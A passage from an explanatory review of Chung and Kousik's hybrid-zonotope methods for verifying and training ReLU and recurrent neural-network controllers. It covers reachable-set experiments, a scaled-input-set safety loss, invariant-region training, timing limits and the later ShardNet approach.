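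Each query takes one intersection, however many steps lie between x₁ and x_t. For a box of starting states, S_t has size (n + 4N_t, N_t, 3N_t), where N_t is the total number of unstable neurons over all steps up to t. The paper emphasizes that the method doesn't unroll the recurrent network into a long feed-forward one. That simplifies the construction, but N_t still grows with time, so the solver has to resolve as many binary choices as it would with an unrolled network.

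The paper recommends forward sets for a plain safety check. The starting set is usually small, so few neurons are unstable, whereas backward sets require S_t over a large domain. Backward sets are more useful after a check has failed, because they contain every starting state that leads to the violation.

The main experiment has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables and two forces. One recurrent network with four memory units represents the carts, and another with eight represents the controller. For a small box of starting states, 3, 5, 6 and 9 neurons are unstable at times 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the last exact set has size (40, 9, 27) and at most 512 leaves. When limited to two binary factors, the sets contain the exact ones but are visibly larger. The paper then computes the exact set of starting states that reach a small unsafe box at time 5, but it gives no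 running times.

The paper's definitions apply a ReLU to the output too, which would make every later state non-negative. The unsafe box in the experiment contains negative velocities, so the last layer there was presumably affine. The paper also builds its set of unsafe sequences as a Cartesian product of the sets for each time step, which mixes states from different trajectories. Stacking each trajectory's states into one vector would keep only real trajectories.

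The result is exact only for the two networks. The first network approximates the motion of the carts, and the computation doesn't include its error.

### Training with a scaled input set

When a check fails, an engineer can add the violating inputs to the training data, but correcting the network at some points may make it fail at others. Chung and Kousik train on the whole set instead. A yes-or-no emptiness test gives no direction for improvement, so they define a number that measures how badly the network fails.

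Chung and Kousik scale the input set Z by replacing the limits −1 and 1 on chosen factors with −r and r. The result, which they call a scaled hybrid zonotope, is smaller than Z when r is below 1 and larger when r is above 1. The operations that build the network's set don't depend on these limits, so the equations stay the same for every r. Let r* be the smallest r for which some input in the scaled set still produces an unsafe output. Finding r* requires solving a MILP with one more variable than the emptiness test. The network is safe on Z exactly when r* is greater than 1, and the loss is 1 − r*.

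Suppose the first output in the running example has a weight w, so that y₁ = w·max(x, 0), and the unsafe region is the box [0.7, 0.8] × [0, 0.1]. With w = 1, the input closest to 0 that gives an unsafe output is x = 0.7, so r* = 0.7 and the loss is 0.3. For any positive w, r* = 0.7/w and the loss is 1 − 0.7/w. The loss falls as w falls, so gradient descent lowers the weight. Once w is below 0.7, the loss is negative and the network is safe.

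The derivative of a MILP's solution is often zero or undefined, because small changes in the weights may leave the best combination of binary values unchanged or make it jump. Chung and Kousik therefore take gradients from the relaxed LP. They add a logarithmic penalty, which keeps the variables away from their limits and gives a usable gradient. A training run repeats the following steps:

1. Build the intersection of the network's output set with U from the current weights.
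2. Solve the relaxed LP and compute how its optimal value changes with the weights.
3. Update the weights.
4. After every five updates, solve the exact MILP and stop if the intersection is empty.

The LP is used only to guide training, and the proof comes from the MILP. The relaxed r is never larger than r*, so apart from the penalty's effect, the relaxed loss is too pessimistic. In the example with w = 1 and neuron ranges from −1 to 1, the relaxation allows an unsafe output at x = 0.4, so the loss is 0.6 instead of 0.3. With ranges from −50 to 50, which Chung and Kousik used in their timing tests, the relaxation allows an unsafe output at x = 0. The plain LP would then return r = 0 for all nearby weights, so the whole gradient would have to come from the penalty. Tighter ranges might therefore help training as well as verification.

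### Keeping a system inside a region

In one application, the controller has to keep a system inside a region forever. It does so if the region is forward-invariant, meaning that every state in the region leads to a state in the region one step later. Checking one step is therefore enough for a guarantee without a time limit, and the set doesn't grow with the number of steps.

Chung and Kousik use a double integrator with a time step of 0.1 and a non-convex region that is the union of two convex ones. The unsafe set is the region's complement within a much larger box, and its size is (84, 22, 60). The controller has only three hidden neurons, and 22 of the MILP's 26 binary factors come from the complement.

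The initial controller let some states leave the region. After 625 updates and 12.6 seconds, the MILP proved the region invariant. Each update took about 0.017 seconds and each MILP check about 0.016 seconds. Chung and Kousik present this as the first training of this kind for a non-convex region.

Chung and Kousik enlarge the region slightly before taking its complement, because the complement includes the region's boundary. But the final proof must use the original region, because otherwise states could leave it by a tiny amount at every step.

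Training was sensitive to its settings. Scaling all nine continuous factors of the region, including those that serve only as slack variables, left the set empty for every r below 1, so the loss gave no useful information. Scaling only five of them worked. Training also failed with a higher learning rate or with plain stochastic gradient descent.

Chung and Kousik also trained a policy that parks a drifting car between obstacles. They worked without a formula for the car's motion, so they trained one network with 24 hidden neurons to predict it and another with 20 to choose the manoeuvre. Time is an input to the prediction network, so one hybrid zonotope covers all moments of the manoeuvre. Training took 80 updates and 13.7 seconds. The proof allows for prediction error, but they estimated the largest error from samples, so a larger error between the samples would invalidate the guarantee.

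### What limits training

Computing the gradient requires inverting matrices, and the work grows with the cube of the set's size. An update took 0.14 seconds with 60 neurons, 1.2 seconds with 120 and 11.9 seconds with 240, so each doubling of the network multiplied the time by about nine or ten. At 240 neurons, the gradient took 97.9 percent of the training time. The exact checks take much less time, so Chung and Kousik suggest running them more often to stop training sooner once the network is safe.

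The method also can't determine whether a solution exists. Some regions can't be made invariant by any controller, and training on one of them would never end. The loss measures only safety, so without a further objective, a network that always gives the same safe output would fully solve the basic problem.

In the later paper *ShardNet*, Chung and Kousik (2026) argue that training on signals from verification is not guaranteed to succeed and can hurt performance. They instead add a final layer that moves each output to a nearby point in a safe set, which may be a union of polyhedra. A second network chooses the polyhedron. The controller is then safe throughout training, so training can focus on performance. On double integrators, ShardNet reached an objective loss three times lower than a method that repairs networks after verification.

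The architecture still requires exact set computations, because it has to be given a correct safe set. One way to get such a set is to train a ReLU network whose negative outputs mark the safe states. Chung and Kousik verify these networks with the same kind of on/off constraints that a hybrid zonotope contains, and they certify safe sets more than three times as large as those from an earlier method. Their largest such network has one hidden layer of 64 neurons.
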